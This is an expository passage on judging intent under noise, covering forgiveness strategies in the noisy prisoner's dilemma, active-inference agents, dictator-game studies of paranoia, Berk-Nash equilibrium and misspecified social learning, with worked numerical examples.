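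Predicting an agent's behaviour is not enough when the observer wants to change the situation. Suppose the observer can spare the agent one of the two steps in the detour example. Given its true goals, the agent would want to skip the second step and keep the first, but with the opposite goals it would want the reverse. Even if the observer predicts exactly how often the agent makes the detour, it can't work out from that which step to remove.

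## Was a harmful act a mistake or a hostile choice?

When a partner who has almost always cooperated defects once, he may have done it deliberately, or he may have meant to cooperate and made a mistake. The observer's judgment depends heavily on how common it thinks such mistakes are.

Suppose a partner defects. Before the move, the observer thought it 95% likely that the partner would mean to cooperate, and the observer assumes that execution noise reverses 10% of intended moves. The probability that the partner meant to cooperate but slipped is 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.095, and the probability that he meant to defect and succeeded is 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.045. The probability that the defection was a slip is therefore 0.095 ÷ (0.095 + 0.045), or 68%. If the observer assumes a noise rate of 1% for the same partner with the same record, the two probabilities become 0.0095 and 0.0495, and the chance of a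 slip falls to 16%.

With p for the prior probability that the partner means to cooperate and ε for the noise rate, the rule is

P(slip | defection) = ε × p ÷ ( ε × p + (1 − ε) × (1 − p) )

Mahadew and Shock note that a slip is the more likely explanation exactly when p is above 1 − ε, that is, when slips are more common than intended defections. For this partner, the more likely explanation changes from an intended defection to a slip when the assumed noise rate rises above 5%.

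Watching for longer doesn't necessarily tell the observer which noise rate to assume. At 10% noise, this partner defects in 14% of rounds. So does a partner who always means to cooperate but slips 14% of the time, or one who never slips but means to defect 14% of the time. If their intentions don't depend on earlier rounds, their records look alike. The observer could count its own slips, since it knows what it meant to do, but this helps only if the partner slips about as often. It could also look for patterns, because a deliberate defection, unlike a slip, is often a response to something earlier in the game. Au and Nau (2006) took this kind of approach to the noisy prisoner's dilemma in *Is it Accidental or Intentional?*

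### Forgiving a fixed share of defections

An older answer does not require working out what the partner meant. It starts from a weakness of tit-for-tat, the strategy of copying the partner's last move. Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, showed that errors drastically worsen tit-for-tat's performance, even when they are arbitrarily rare.

When one of two cooperating tit-for-tat players defects by mistake, the other defects in the next round, while the first copies the other's earlier cooperation. They keep swapping roles until another mistake either restores cooperation or leaves both defecting. Over a long game, each of the four combinations of moves occurs in a quarter of the rounds. With the usual payoffs, each player averages (3 + 0 + 5 + 1) ÷ 4 = 2.25 points per round, instead of the 3 they would get from constant cooperation. *Automata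 representation of successful strategies for social dilemmas* points out that two players who choose at random do equally well. The long-run average is the same at a 0.1% error rate as at 10%, although it takes longer to reach when errors are rarer.

Molander's remedy was to add some unconditional generosity. A generous tit-for-tat player always answers cooperation with cooperation and randomly forgives a fixed share of defections. According to the philosopher Patrick Grim, Nowak and Sigmund showed in 1992 that this strategy, rather than plain tit-for-tat, wins in simulated populations whose members make random errors.

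The payoffs determine how much a player can safely forgive. Against a generous player, a single defection gains 5 − 3 = 2 points at once. If the generous player retaliates in the next round, the defector loses the 3 points it would have earned from mutual cooperation. Retaliation two thirds of the time therefore costs the defector 2 points on average, which cancels the gain. A partner who always defects earns 5 points when forgiven and 1 when not, so it averages less than 3 as long as the player forgives less than half of its defections. The safe share is the smaller of the two limits, as in the formula in the documentation of egttools, a software package for evolutionary game theory:

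share forgiven = min{ 1 − (T − R) ÷ (R − S), (R − P) ÷ (T − P) }

Here T = 5 is the payoff for defecting alone, R = 3 for mutual cooperation, P = 1 for mutual defection and S = 0 for cooperating alone. The result is one third. *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition* (Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund, 1997) gives the same share.

This rule works without a theory of the partner, because it limits what anyone can gain by defecting, whatever their reason. Its randomness is important. Tit-for-two-tats retaliates only after two defections in a row, so a partner who defects every other round never triggers retaliation and averages 4 points per round. The same partner averages exactly 3 against generous tit-for-tat. *Evolution of strategies in iterated games* nevertheless describes tit-for-two-tats as both forgiving and resistant to exploitation.

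The formula leaves out the noise rate. *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints* analyses a game in which players take turns to help each other, and finds that errors reduce how much a player can forgive without encouraging defection. If helping takes 1 point from the helper and gives the other player 3, a player who has just cooperated can forgive at most 67% of defections when nobody makes errors, and at most 58% when the error rate is 10%. Above an error rate of one third, no strategy of this kind keeps cooperation stable.

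Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, list contrition as one of two alternatives to generosity. Under contrition, the player who defected by mistake makes amends. In contrite tit-for-tat, a player who defects without provocation loses its good standing. It then cooperates while its partner retaliates once, after which both are in good standing again. Boerlijst and colleagues show that this corrects mistaken defections quickly but fails when a player misperceives a move. If one player wrongly believes that the other has lost its standing, the two fall into the same run of retaliation as tit-for-tat players.

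The other alternative is win-stay lose-shift, also known as Pavlov. A player repeats its last move after earning 3 or 5 points and changes it after earning 0 or 1. When one of two such players defects by mistake, it earns 5 points and so defects again. Its partner, who earned 0, switches to defecting. Both then earn 1 point and switch back to cooperating.

### Inferring what the partner meant

Mahadew and Shock wanted forgiveness to depend on the evidence about a particular partner. They compared two active-inference agents that rank plans by expected free energy. The intention agent's hidden state is the moves the two players meant to make, while the record-only agent's state is the moves they actually made.

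Neither agent knows its partner's strategy at the start. Each begins with one imaginary observation of every possible transition between states, then counts the transitions it sees to estimate how the partner responds to each combination of moves. The intention agent also knows the true noise rate, which is the same for both players.

The agents played the prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs. They faced tit-for-tat, win-stay lose-shift or a copy of themselves, at noise rates from 0 to 25%. The results for each condition are averages over 30 simulations of 5,000 rounds.

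Against tit-for-tat, the intention agent did better than the record-only agent until the noise reached 25%, when the two did about equally well. At 10% noise, the intention agent tried cooperation early on, learned that its partner reciprocated and then cooperated about 90% of the time. The record-only agent moved towards cooperation much more slowly. The size of the advantage is less clear, because in shorter runs of 1,000 rounds, which the researchers used to choose each agent's settings, both agents averaged 2.57 points per round at 10% noise and 2.37 at 15%.

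Representing intentions wasn't enough by itself to make mutual cooperation common. Without the reward for gaining information, neither agent reached mutual cooperation with tit-for-tat in more than 20% of rounds, and the intention agent did slightly worse than the other. It could represent the partner's intentions, but without that reward it had too little reason to find out how the partner would respond.

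Against win-stay lose-shift, mutual cooperation collapsed at every noise rate above zero, but the intention agent and the record-only agent still scored high because both learned to keep defecting. Without noise, a win-stay lose-shift player facing a constant defector alternates between cooperating and defecting, so the defector earns 5 and 1 in turn and averages 3, the same as from mutual cooperation. The intention agent earned slightly less than the record-only agent because its tendency to forgive delayed this exploitation.

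When each agent played a copy of itself, the intention agents did better than the record-only agents at 5% noise and about equally well at 10%. As noise rose from 10% to 15%, the intention agents' mutual cooperation fell from about 60% of rounds to 25%, and they earned less than the record-only agents, whose cooperation declined gradually. The intention agents' results varied widely from run to run around these noise levels because some pairs kept cooperating and others stopped.

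Mahadew and Shock didn't test a fixed forgiveness rule, but the results of one are easy to calculate. At 10% noise, a generous tit-for-tat player cooperates 90% of the time after its partner cooperates and 37% of the time after its partner defects. Two such players each cooperate 79% of the time in the long run and average 2.74 points. The table compares calculated averages for fixed strategies with the intention agents' simulated scores.

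| Pair of players | Points per round at 5% noise | 10% | 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat (calculated) | 2.25 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| Generous tit-for-tat (calculated) | 2.86 | 2.74 | 2.64 |
| Intention agents, standard starting beliefs | 2.84 | 2.69 | 2.11 |
| Intention agents that start by expecting reciprocity | 2.91 | 2.87 | 2.81 |
| Both always mean to cooperate (calculated) | 2.95 | 2.89 | 2.83 |

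In self-play, the more elaborate agent with its standard starting beliefs does no better than a rule that forgives one defection in three, and it does much worse at 15% noise. Unlike the fixed rule, it can adapt to different partners, but much of its success in self-play depends on its starting beliefs.

In the Stag Hunt, where neither player gains by defecting on a cooperator, the two designs performed similarly and neither collapsed sharply. Whether a partner defected on purpose matters less in this game because neither player has to guard against exploitation.

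### How many defections count as accidents

Mahadew and Shock also derive a formula for how many defections an observer should forgive over several rounds. They compare two hypotheses about a run of h rounds, in which the partner either meant to cooperate every time or meant to defect every time. If p is the chance that the partner means to cooperate in a given round, the cooperative hypothesis has prior probability p^h. Every defection divides the odds on this hypothesis by (1 − ε) ÷ ε, and every cooperative move multiplies them by the same amount. The largest number of defections that leaves the cooperative hypothesis more likely is

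k\* = ½ × [ h + ln( p^h ÷ (1 − p^h) ) ÷ ln( (1 − ε) ÷ ε ) ], rounded down

If the observer initially considers the two hypotheses equally likely, it forgives a partner who defected in fewer than half of the rounds. A prior more favourable to the partner raises this limit.

At 10% noise, the agents in self-play had learned a p of 0.907 by round 500, and they planned five rounds ahead. The prior probability is therefore 0.907^5 = 0.614, which gives odds of 1.59. The natural log of those odds, 0.46, divided by ln 9 (2.20) is 0.21. Adding the five rounds and halving the total gives a threshold of 2.6, so the observer should forgive up to two defections in five rounds, which matches the researchers' table.

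But the formula is too lenient, because it leaves out the possibility that the partner meant to cooperate in some rounds and defect in others. After two defections in five rounds, it gives a 93% chance that the partner meant to cooperate throughout. Suppose instead that the partner independently means to cooperate with probability 0.907 in each round. Each defection then has a 52% chance of being a slip, and each of the three cooperative moves has a 99% chance of being intended. The chance that the partner meant to cooperate in all five rounds is 0.52² × 0.99³, or about 26%.

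Mahadew and Shock report that including such mixed sequences doesn't change the limit at 5% or 10% noise, which contradicts this calculation. Their comparison also lists a limit of one defection for the case above, where their formula gives two. The error would affect the analysis but not the simulations, because the agents update their beliefs round by round and don't use the formula.

### Why the intention agents stopped cooperating

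Mahadew and Shock attribute the collapse to how long cooperative intentions last, not to a failure to recognise noise. In their account, an agent that plans five rounds ahead stops cooperating when its partner is unlikely to keep intending to cooperate through all five. The table shows their figures for self-play, and the last column shows how often both players would be seen to cooperate if they always meant to.

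| Noise | Learned chance that the partner means to cooperate | Same, for five rounds running | Observed mutual cooperation | Highest rate that slips allow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 79% | 80% | 90% |
| 10% | 91% | 61% | 60% | 81% |
| 15% | 76% | 26% | 25% | 72% |

The third and fourth columns agree closely, but the researchers acknowledge that three points can't establish a rule. The columns also measure different things, since the third concerns only intentions, while slips lower the values in the fourth.

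The shorter tuning runs give another reason for doubt. If the explanation is right, an agent that plans further ahead should stop cooperating at a lower noise rate, because at a p of 0.907 the chance of cooperative intentions for ten rounds in a row is 38%. Yet at 10% noise, agents that planned ten rounds ahead cooperated with each other in 74% of rounds, the same as agents that planned five rounds ahead. Planning distance made little difference at 15% noise either, though p may have been different in the tuning runs.

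How often the agents revised their estimates mattered much more. At 5% noise, pairs that planned five rounds ahead cooperated in 16% of rounds if they updated their model of the partner every five rounds, and in 82% if they updated it every 50. Starting beliefs also had a large effect. At 15% noise, pairs that began by expecting reciprocity reached 71% mutual cooperation, compared with 26% for pairs with the standard prior and 14% for pairs that began by expecting defection. Since slips alone limit the rate to 72%, the pairs that expected reciprocity must have meant to cooperate almost all the time. All three groups had the same noise rate, so noise alone doesn't explain the collapse in cooperation.

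The way the agents learn from each other seems to explain these results. Each assumes that its partner follows a fixed rule, and estimates that rule by counting its partner's moves. If agent A treats a slip by agent B as deliberate, A retaliates. B then counts the retaliation as evidence about A's rule and becomes less willing to cooperate, which gives A more defections to count. Each mistakes the other's temporary reaction for a lasting trait. Mahadew and Shock acknowledge that the partner's rule isn't actually fixed here, and suggest that agents could forget old evidence or look for signs that the partner has changed. Tit-for-tat can't enter this cycle because its rule never changes.

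The researchers nevertheless argue that the spiral comes from accurate inference. This is true of its later stages, when each agent correctly infers that the other meant to defect. But the spiral can begin when both agents mean to cooperate and one mistakes the other's slip for a deliberate defection. At 15% noise and the learned p of 0.761, a single defection has only a 36% chance of being a slip. An agent that retaliates whenever a slip is the less likely explanation will therefore punish many accidents, even if its probabilities are correct.

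An agent may also be right that a defection was deliberate but wrong about its partner's character. After the first retaliation, A intends to defect because it believes B is hostile, and would cooperate if it believed otherwise. An observer who concluded that A was a hostile type would predict its next move correctly but misunderstand what could lead A to cooperate.

### Which part of the intention agent helped

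The intention agent has two advantages over the record-only agent. It can represent what its partner meant, and it knows the true noise rate. Mahadew and Shock consider the first more fundamental, because an agent that doesn't represent intentions can't use a noise rate. But they also report that a record-only agent whose prior reflected the noise recovered much of the benefit, although its learning was biased and it underestimated the noise. A record-only agent can therefore make crude use of information about noise. Because the intention agent has both advantages in the main comparison, that comparison can't show how much of the benefit comes from each.

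The intention agent always has the right noise rate, so the study doesn't test what happens when that rate is wrong. The single-defection formula suggests the effect could be large. At 10% noise and the learned p of 0.907, the intention agent gives a defection a 52% chance of being a slip. An agent with the same p that assumed 5% noise would put the chance at 34%. It would also treat more of its partner's slips as intentional, which would probably lower its estimate of p and make it even less forgiving. The observer of the clumsy friend in the earlier example made the same mistake. Mahadew and Shock propose that an agent could infer the noise rate along with the intentions, but it would then have to deal with the ambiguity between a clumsy partner and an occasionally hostile one.

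### How people judge harmful intent

Psychologists have studied similar judgements with the dictator game, in which one person divides some money and the other must accept the result. An unfair division may come from greed or from a wish to harm the other person. The alternative to hostility here is selfishness rather than a mistake, but the observer still has to decide which motive better explains the act.

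The research is mainly about paranoia, the unfounded belief that others mean harm, which many people have to some degree. Saalfeld, Ramadan and colleagues (2018), in *Experimentally induced social threat increases paranoid thinking*, measured existing paranoia in 2,030 people recruited online. At least ten days later, more than 1,200 of them took part in each of two tasks. Participants saw a partner either share 50 cents equally or keep it all, and rated how far the partner was motivated by self-interest and by a wish to reduce the participant's bonus.

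Participants attributed more harmful intent to partners of higher social status and to those with different politics. More paranoid people attributed more harm in general, but these social threats didn't raise their ratings significantly more than other people's. Saalfeld and colleagues had predicted a stronger reaction. In Bayes' rule, a higher prior raises the log-odds of harm by the same amount whatever the evidence, so a difference in priors would produce a higher baseline with an equal increase. The estimates aren't precise enough to rule out a modest difference in how strongly people react.

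Researchers also can't use a single judgement to separate a person's prior from the weight they give to evidence. Suppose one person thinks a partner is 20% likely to mean harm, and that an unfair split is four times as likely from a partner who means harm as from one who doesn't. After one unfair split, this person puts the chance of harmful intent at 50%. So does someone who started at 50% and thinks unfair splits aren't evidence of intent. After a second, the first person is at 80% and the other is still at 50%. Researchers therefore need a series of judgements about the same partner.

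Barnby, Bell and colleagues (2020), in *Reduction in social learning and increased policy uncertainty about harmful intent*, analysed such a series from 1,754 people. Each person met a fair, a partly fair and an unfair dictator, in varying order, and rated both motives after each of six decisions. The fitted model gives each person starting expectations of harm and self-interest, and an uncertainty about each. It also includes how much people carry over from one partner to the next, and how loosely they think a partner's character determines that partner's decisions. The looser they think this connection is, the less they learn from each decision.

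After controlling for the other parameters, the researchers found that more paranoid people expected more harm at the start and treated behaviour as weaker evidence of character. They didn't generally carry over less from earlier partners, but the link between expecting more harm and carrying over little was stronger among them. The researchers suggest that such people attend more to the immediate situation and less to what they already know about others.

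*D2/D3 dopamine supports the precision of mental state inferences* (Barnby, Bell and colleagues, 2024) later used a similar model to test the effect of haloperidol, a drug that blocks some dopamine receptors. Twenty-eight people played the game after taking haloperidol and after taking a placebo. On haloperidol, they attributed less harmful intent and more self-interest to their partners. In the fitted model, a partner's decisions had more effect on their beliefs about harm, and they carried over more from the previous partner.

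The drug didn't change how consistently participants expected partners to act in character. Apart from a tiny correction, the model represents this consistency by raising the probabilities from Bayes' rule to a power and rescaling them. If the rule gives odds of 4 to 1 that a partner means harm, the model takes the square root for a person with a consistency parameter of 2, giving odds of 2 to 1. In the 2020 study, paranoia was associated with a looser connection between character and behaviour. The drug lowered attributions of harm without changing that connection, so it didn't simply reverse the pattern linked to paranoia. The study had only 28 participants, so this difference needs confirmation.

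### What a fitted model can show about a person

To fit such a model, researchers find the parameter values that best reproduce a person's ratings. They then check whether the method can recover known values from simulated data. In the haloperidol study, the recovered parameters correlated above 0.71 with the values that generated the data. This shows that the ratings contain enough information to estimate the parameters if people reason as the model assumes, but it doesn't test whether people reason that way.

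The model's fit also leaves many other explanations possible. In the 2020 study, participants could give any of 81 combinations of the two ratings. The model typically assigned a probability of about 7% to the combination a participant actually gave, compared with 1.2% for random guessing. Data simulated from the model reproduced the main differences between groups, so the model describes average behaviour better than it predicts individual answers.

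The model fit slightly worse for more paranoid people, and worse for people whose fitted parameters showed greater uncertainty about their partners. A person who believes that partners act inconsistently may give variable ratings. But someone who is distracted, or who follows a consistent rule that the model leaves out, may also give ratings that appear variable under the model. The fitted parameters can then reflect a fault in the model rather than the person's beliefs about others. Similarly, a model that assumed an alien had one fixed goal treated its detours as random movement.

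In the dictator game, the researchers know what the partner did but not whether he was greedy or hostile. Even if a model fit the participants' ratings perfectly, the researchers couldn't tell from the ratings alone whether a suspicious participant was mistaken.

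## Does further interaction correct a wrong model or confirm it?

A person who watches a borrower deal with other lenders sees every loan, whatever he thinks of the borrower. A lender sees only her own loans, and she lends only if she trusts the borrower enough, so her beliefs determine what evidence she gets next.

Suppose lending is profitable only if the borrower repays more than two thirds of the time, and this borrower repays 80% of his loans. The lender estimates his repayment rate by counting repayments and defaults, starting with three imaginary repayments and one imaginary default, so her first estimate is 75%. If he defaults on the first real loan, her estimate falls to 60% and she stops lending. If he repays it, later defaults may still stop her. Over an unlimited series of loans, there is a 50% chance that she will stop at some point. Her estimate then stays fixed somewhere between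 60% and 67%, while the estimate of someone who kept watching his loans from other lenders would approach 80%.

Interaction can preserve the lender's unwarranted distrust, but it removes her unwarranted trust. If the borrower repaid only half of his loans, she would be certain to stop lending to him sooner or later.

### Beliefs that fit the evidence they produce

The lender who has stopped lending is in a self-confirming equilibrium, where each player does what is best according to her beliefs and those beliefs agree with everything she observes. A player's beliefs can still be wrong about what would happen if she acted differently. This lender's model allows for the true repayment rate, so she could correct her estimate by making a small loan now and then.

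Esponda and Pouzo define a wider concept in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, which also covers players whose models exclude the truth. Each player must do what is best according to her belief, and her belief must contain only the hypotheses that best fit the data her own play produces. For a single player, the best-fitting hypotheses θ are those that minimise

Σ σ(a) × D( P(· | a) ‖ Q(· | a, θ) )

Here σ(a) is how often she takes action a, P is the true distribution of results after that action, and Q is the distribution according to θ. Unlike the data in Berk's theorem, the weights σ(a) depend on her actions. If every player's model includes the truth and the data identify a single distribution of results, a Berk-Nash equilibrium is an ordinary Nash equilibrium. If the models include the truth but the data are consistent with several distributions, it is a self-confirming equilibrium.

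Suppose an observer chooses in each round whether to trust a partner or guard against him. Trusting earns 1 point if he cooperates and loses 1 if he defects. Guarding earns nothing, but she still sees his move. She assumes that he cooperates at some fixed rate θ whatever she does, so she trusts him when she estimates that θ is above 50%. In fact, he cooperates in 80% of rounds when she trusts him and in 30% when she guards.

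If she trusts him in a share q of rounds, the best-fitting θ is his overall rate of cooperation, 0.8q + 0.3(1 − q). There are three equilibria:

| How often she trusts him | Best-fitting θ | Her best action at that θ | Points per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 80% | trust | 0.60 |
| In 40% of rounds | 50% | either | 0.24 |
| Never | 30% | guard | 0 |

The middle equilibrium is unstable because trusting him slightly more often raises θ and makes trusting him look better. If she never trusts him, her forecasts are accurate, but she misses out on 0.6 points per round.

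Unlike the lender, this observer can't correct her mistake with a few experiments. If she trusts him in 10% of rounds as a test, θ rises only to 35% and she still prefers to guard. The records show that he responds well to trust, but her model doesn't separate the rounds in which she trusted him from the others. Esponda and Pouzo stress this difference between a misspecified model and a lack of evidence.

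The same error has the opposite effect with a partner who exploits trust. Suppose he cooperates in 30% of rounds when she trusts him and in 80% when she guards. θ falls to 30% if she always trusts him, which makes her want to guard, and rises to 80% if she always guards, which makes her want to trust. In the only equilibrium, she trusts him in 60% of rounds and loses 0.24 points per round, although always guarding would lose nothing. Her actions may also never settle. *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* credits Nyarko with showing in 1991 that a misspecified learner can cycle between actions forever in this way.

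Esponda and Pouzo prove that if the players' behaviour settles down, it settles on a Berk-Nash equilibrium. But their players treat their surroundings as stationary and ignore how their own actions affect the others' later play. The theorem therefore doesn't cover someone who cooperates now to build a reputation.

In one example, an instructor praises or criticises a student after each performance. The performances are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, so her feedback has no effect. She overlooks that an unusually bad performance tends to be followed by a better one. If she honestly criticises everything below average and praises the rest, performance rises by 0.8 standard deviations on average after criticism and falls by 0.8 after praise, so she concludes that criticism helps and praise harms.

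She then has a reason to criticise good work too, although in the example dishonest feedback carries a penalty that grows with the size of the lie. If the penalty is 2 points per standard deviation, she criticises about 81% of performances. Praise then follows only the best work, so performance falls by 1.43 standard deviations on average after it, and praise looks even more harmful than before.

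Sometimes several explanations fit the learner's data equally well, and a Berk-Nash equilibrium allows belief in any of them. *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* shows that when the possibilities form a continuum, Bayes' rule itself favours explanations that need fewer exact coincidences. For example, a worker with a poor career could have no ability, or could have ability that her circumstances exactly cancel out. She eventually blames only her lack of ability, even though the data can't distinguish the two explanations.

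### Wrong types that trap an agent and wrong types that do no harm

Albrecht and colleagues ask when an agent with the wrong list of types can still complete a task. In their example, the agent must choose the same action as its partner, who alternates L, R, L, R. The agent considers only one type of partner, which alternates R, L, R, L, so in every round it expects to match its partner and fails. Because it has no other type to shift its belief to, it keeps failing, although choosing the other action even once would complete the task.

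A list of types is called critical if it can trap the agent in a set of situations that it never leaves, where the task is still possible and the agent believes it is choosing the right action. Wrong types don't always have this effect. Suppose the agent's list contains one type that always plays R and another that repeats L, R, R. Each predicts only about half of the partner's moves correctly, but both predict R in the second round, when the partner does play R. The agent therefore completes the task by the second round.

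A designer can prevent the trap by adding a method that learns the partner's behaviour from scratch. The method's predictions would eventually match the alternation, and belief would shift towards the method. This works only if the method can learn what the partner does.

Albrecht and colleagues also give a condition under which an agent with wrong types for its partner has exactly the same chance of finishing by any given deadline as it would if it always knew the partner's type. The condition is that the real process is bisimilar to an ideal one in which the agent has that knowledge. Two processes are bisimilar if their situations can be sorted into groups such that both processes start in the same group, finished situations are grouped only with finished ones, and both processes move from each group to every other with the same probabilities.

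Suppose the agent facing the alternating partner thinks he always plays L. The agent is wrong about half of his moves, but it plays L in the first round and finishes at once, as a fully informed agent would, so the rounds it is wrong about never happen.

Standard software can check for bisimilarity, but it needs the partner's true type. An agent facing a stranger therefore can't run the check, though a designer can use it to test a list against partners the agent is likely to meet. The guarantee also covers only whether the task is completed, so the agent could finish on time with a completely wrong idea of what its partner wanted.

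### Small errors in a crowd

People often judge a product or a candidate by watching what others choose. Frick, Iijima and Ishii (2020), in *Misinterpreting Others and the Fragility of Social Learning*, study a large population in which each person gets one private piece of evidence, then repeatedly meets strangers and sees their choices. These choices depend on tastes as well as beliefs. If people know how tastes vary in the population, everyone eventually learns the truth. But an arbitrarily small error about tastes can make everyone certain of the same answer, whatever the truth is.

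In an invented example, a product's quality lies between −1 and 1, and a person buys it if their taste plus its quality is above zero. Tastes follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, but everyone thinks the standard deviation is 0.99. Quality is really 0.8 and everyone starts out knowing this, so 78.8% of people buy. Because they assume a standard deviation of 0.99, people infer from that share that quality is 0.792. In the next round they act on 0.792, slightly fewer buy, and the inferred quality falls by another 1%.

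| Assumed spread of tastes | Inferred quality after 10 rounds | After 100 rounds | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.29 | 0 |
| 1.00 (correct) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1.01 | 0.88 | 1 | 1 |

Belief can settle at an intermediate quality only if people expect the same share of buyers as they see. With an assumed spread of 0.99, the two shares are equal only at a quality of 0. This condition doesn't depend on the true quality, so a product with a quality of −0.8 would end up with the same reputation. Frick and colleagues say that learning has become decoupled from the truth. People rely less and less on their private evidence, and other people's choices reflect quality only through their beliefs. By contrast, someone who repeatedly saw evidence produced by the product itself, and misread it by 1%, would stay about 1% wrong.

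With an assumed spread of 1.01, the final belief still depends on the product's true quality, going to 1 if quality is above average and to −1 if it is below. Frick and colleagues prove that a wide class of errors leads to a limited number of final beliefs in this way. They also find that learning is less vulnerable to such errors when there are fewer possible answers. If people knew that quality was either 0.8 or −0.8, the share of buyers in the first round would still fit 0.8 much better, and the small error would not accumulate.

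Bohren and Hauser (2017), in *Learning with Heterogeneous Misspecified Models*, reach the opposite conclusion about small errors. In their model, people act one after another, and each sees a private signal and all earlier choices. If everyone's model is nearly correct, everyone learns the truth with probability 1. The two results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions:

| | Frick and colleagues | Bohren and Hauser |
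|---|---|---|
| Possible answers | a continuum | two |
| Choices each person sees | those of strangers they meet | those of everyone before them |
| New evidence in people's choices | fades as they rely on one another | never disappears |
| Effect of a small error | can destroy learning | none in the long run |

The last assumption about new evidence matters most. For each possible answer, Bohren and Hauser require an action that people take more often when that answer is true, whatever they currently believe. This holds if, for example, some people always decide from their own evidence alone. Frick and colleagues report that without such a condition, learning from public choices is fragile even with a finite number of possible answers, because once people are confident, their choices provide no new information.

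In the product example, suppose one buyer in ten is independent in this way and always judges quality directly, while the others still assume the wrong spread of 0.99 and infer quality from the overall share of buyers. Belief then settles at about 0.72 instead of 0. If only one buyer in a hundred judges directly, it settles at about 0.38. A little independent evidence prevents a complete failure, but how close people get to the truth depends on how much of it they have.

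### Underrating what others know

Some errors about other people improve learning. Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues (2024), in *The Hazards and Benefits of Condescension in Social Learning*, study people who act in turn and misjudge the quality of each other's private evidence. A person who slightly underrates the others' evidence relies more on their own. Their choice is worse on average, but everyone who comes later can learn more from it.

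The researchers use a parameter, α, to describe how rare strong evidence is. The chance that a person's own evidence leaves one answer with a probability below x is roughly proportional to x^α, so a higher α means strong evidence is rarer. The table gives their results for a true α of 2.

| Assumed α for other people | What happens |
|---|---|
| Below 2 (overrates them) | everyone may end up copying a wrong choice |
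| 2 (correct) | everyone is eventually right, but the expected number of wrong choices is infinite |
| Between 2 and 3 | everyone is eventually right, and the expected number of wrong choices is finite |
| 3 or more | people keep switching between the two choices for ever |

The expected number of wrong choices can be infinite even though each sequence contains only finitely many, because very long runs of mistakes aren't rare enough. People who slightly underrate others end such runs sooner. The underrating is slight only in terms of the exponent, α. With an assumed α of 2.5, people underestimate the chance of evidence that puts the probability of one answer below 1% by a factor of about ten, and by more for stronger evidence.

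Huang (2026), in *Learning About Informativeness*, considers people who don't know whether their private signals contain any information. If they never settle on one choice, an outsider who sees only their choices can learn that the signals are worthless. But if worthless signals are rarely extreme, people usually copy one another and reach a consensus, just as they would with good information. The outsider then can't tell from further agreement whether they know anything.

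### When a wrong model earns more

Poor results don't always drive out wrong models, because in games a player with a wrong model can earn more than one with a correct model. He and Libgober (2020), in *Misspecified Learning and Evolutionary Stability*, consider a population made up of groups that hold different models. Players fit their group's model to their own experience, play games with one another and can see which group an opponent belongs to. Models whose holders earn more become more common.

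Suppose two firms sell the same product, production is free, and the price is 12 minus their total output. If both understand this, each produces 4 units and earns 16. Now suppose one firm is new and thinks the price depends only on its own output q, as c − q/2. It estimates c from its sales and produces c units. Its rival has the correct model, takes the new firm's output as given and produces less. The new firm's estimate settles at 6, so it produces 6 units, the rival produces 3 and the price is 3. The new firm earns 18. It gains the advantage of committing to a high output without knowing that its rival responds to that output.

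The new firm's ability to learn matters if the market varies. The table shows what each kind of firm earns against a rival with the correct model when the number in the price formula is 12 and when it is 6.

| Firm's model | Number is 12 | Number is 6 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 16 | 4 | 10 |
| Wrong, with c fixed at 6 | 18 | 0 | 9 |
| Wrong, but learns c | 18 | 4.5 | 11.25 |

He and Libgober prove a general version of this. Under certain conditions, the only wrong models that can invade a population holding the correct model are those that let their holders learn. They say the most successful invader has an illusion of control, because it leaves out the opponent's influence on the result. In other games, where one fixed commitment works well in every situation, a player with a rigid false belief can also succeed.

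The advantage can disappear as a wrong model spreads. If every firm in the example used the wrong formula, each would produce 4.8 units in the larger market and earn only 11.52. A single firm with the correct model would then earn 12.96, so neither model would drive out the other. He and Libgober also find that a model can do badly while it is rare but well once it is common, because its holders can learn more profitable beliefs from their games with one another. A model's success therefore isn't evidence that it describes other people correctly.

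### Sharing interpretations as well as beliefs

People also tell each other how to read evidence. In *Contagious Misinterpretations*, Rodríguez Farrés and Cerquides (2026) model people who each have a belief about which hypothesis is true and an interpretation of each hypothesis, meaning how likely they think every possible observation would be if that hypothesis were true. In each round, people average their contacts' interpretations, average their contacts' beliefs and then update on a new observation. They can adopt one person's interpretations while trusting another person's conclusions.

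The researchers prove that everyone's interpretations converge to a common one, which is closest to those of the most influential people. Their beliefs then concentrate on the hypothesis that best explains the whole group's observations under that interpretation.

Suppose a group is judging the clumsy friend from the first example, who slips in 25% of rounds. Everyone agrees that a hostile person would defect in 50% of rounds, but strict members think a friendly person would defect in 5%, and lenient members think 20%. The strict members have 30% of the influence over beliefs but 80% over interpretations. If the group shares only beliefs, it concludes that he is friendly. If it also shares interpretations, everyone comes to expect a friendly person to defect in only 6.7% of rounds, and the group becomes certain he is hostile.

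If the lenient members had had most of the influence over interpretations, sharing interpretations could have corrected a group that was heading for the wrong verdict. Rodríguez Farrés and Cerquides show that sharing can't help if everyone already interprets the true hypothesis correctly, and that it can do harm if people see different kinds of evidence. In their model, people never check an interpretation against the evidence. A real group might notice that the friend defects more often than a friendly person would under either standard, so the model may overstate how long a bad interpretation lasts.

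### When errors shrink, persist or grow

A wrong belief about someone can also change how closely an evaluator watches them. *Implicit Incentive Provision with Misspecified Learning* (Echenique and Li, 2025) studies an evaluator who has a fixed, wrong belief about a person's ability and learns how much that person responds to assessment. In one example, a school underrates a girl's ability. When she does better than expected, the school attributes this to an aptitude for studying and assesses her more closely. She then works harder, but the school never revises its view of her ability.

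In a simple version of their model, average performance is ability plus h × b, where h is how closely the evaluator assesses the person and b is how strongly the person responds. The true b is 1, and the evaluator sets h to half its estimate of b. The table shows the estimates the evaluator reaches if it keeps h at 0.5 and if it adjusts h as it learns.

| Error about ability | Estimate of b with h fixed | With h adjusted |
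|---|---|---|
| Underrated by 0.10 | 1.20 | 1.17 |
| Overrated by 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Overrated by 0.12 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
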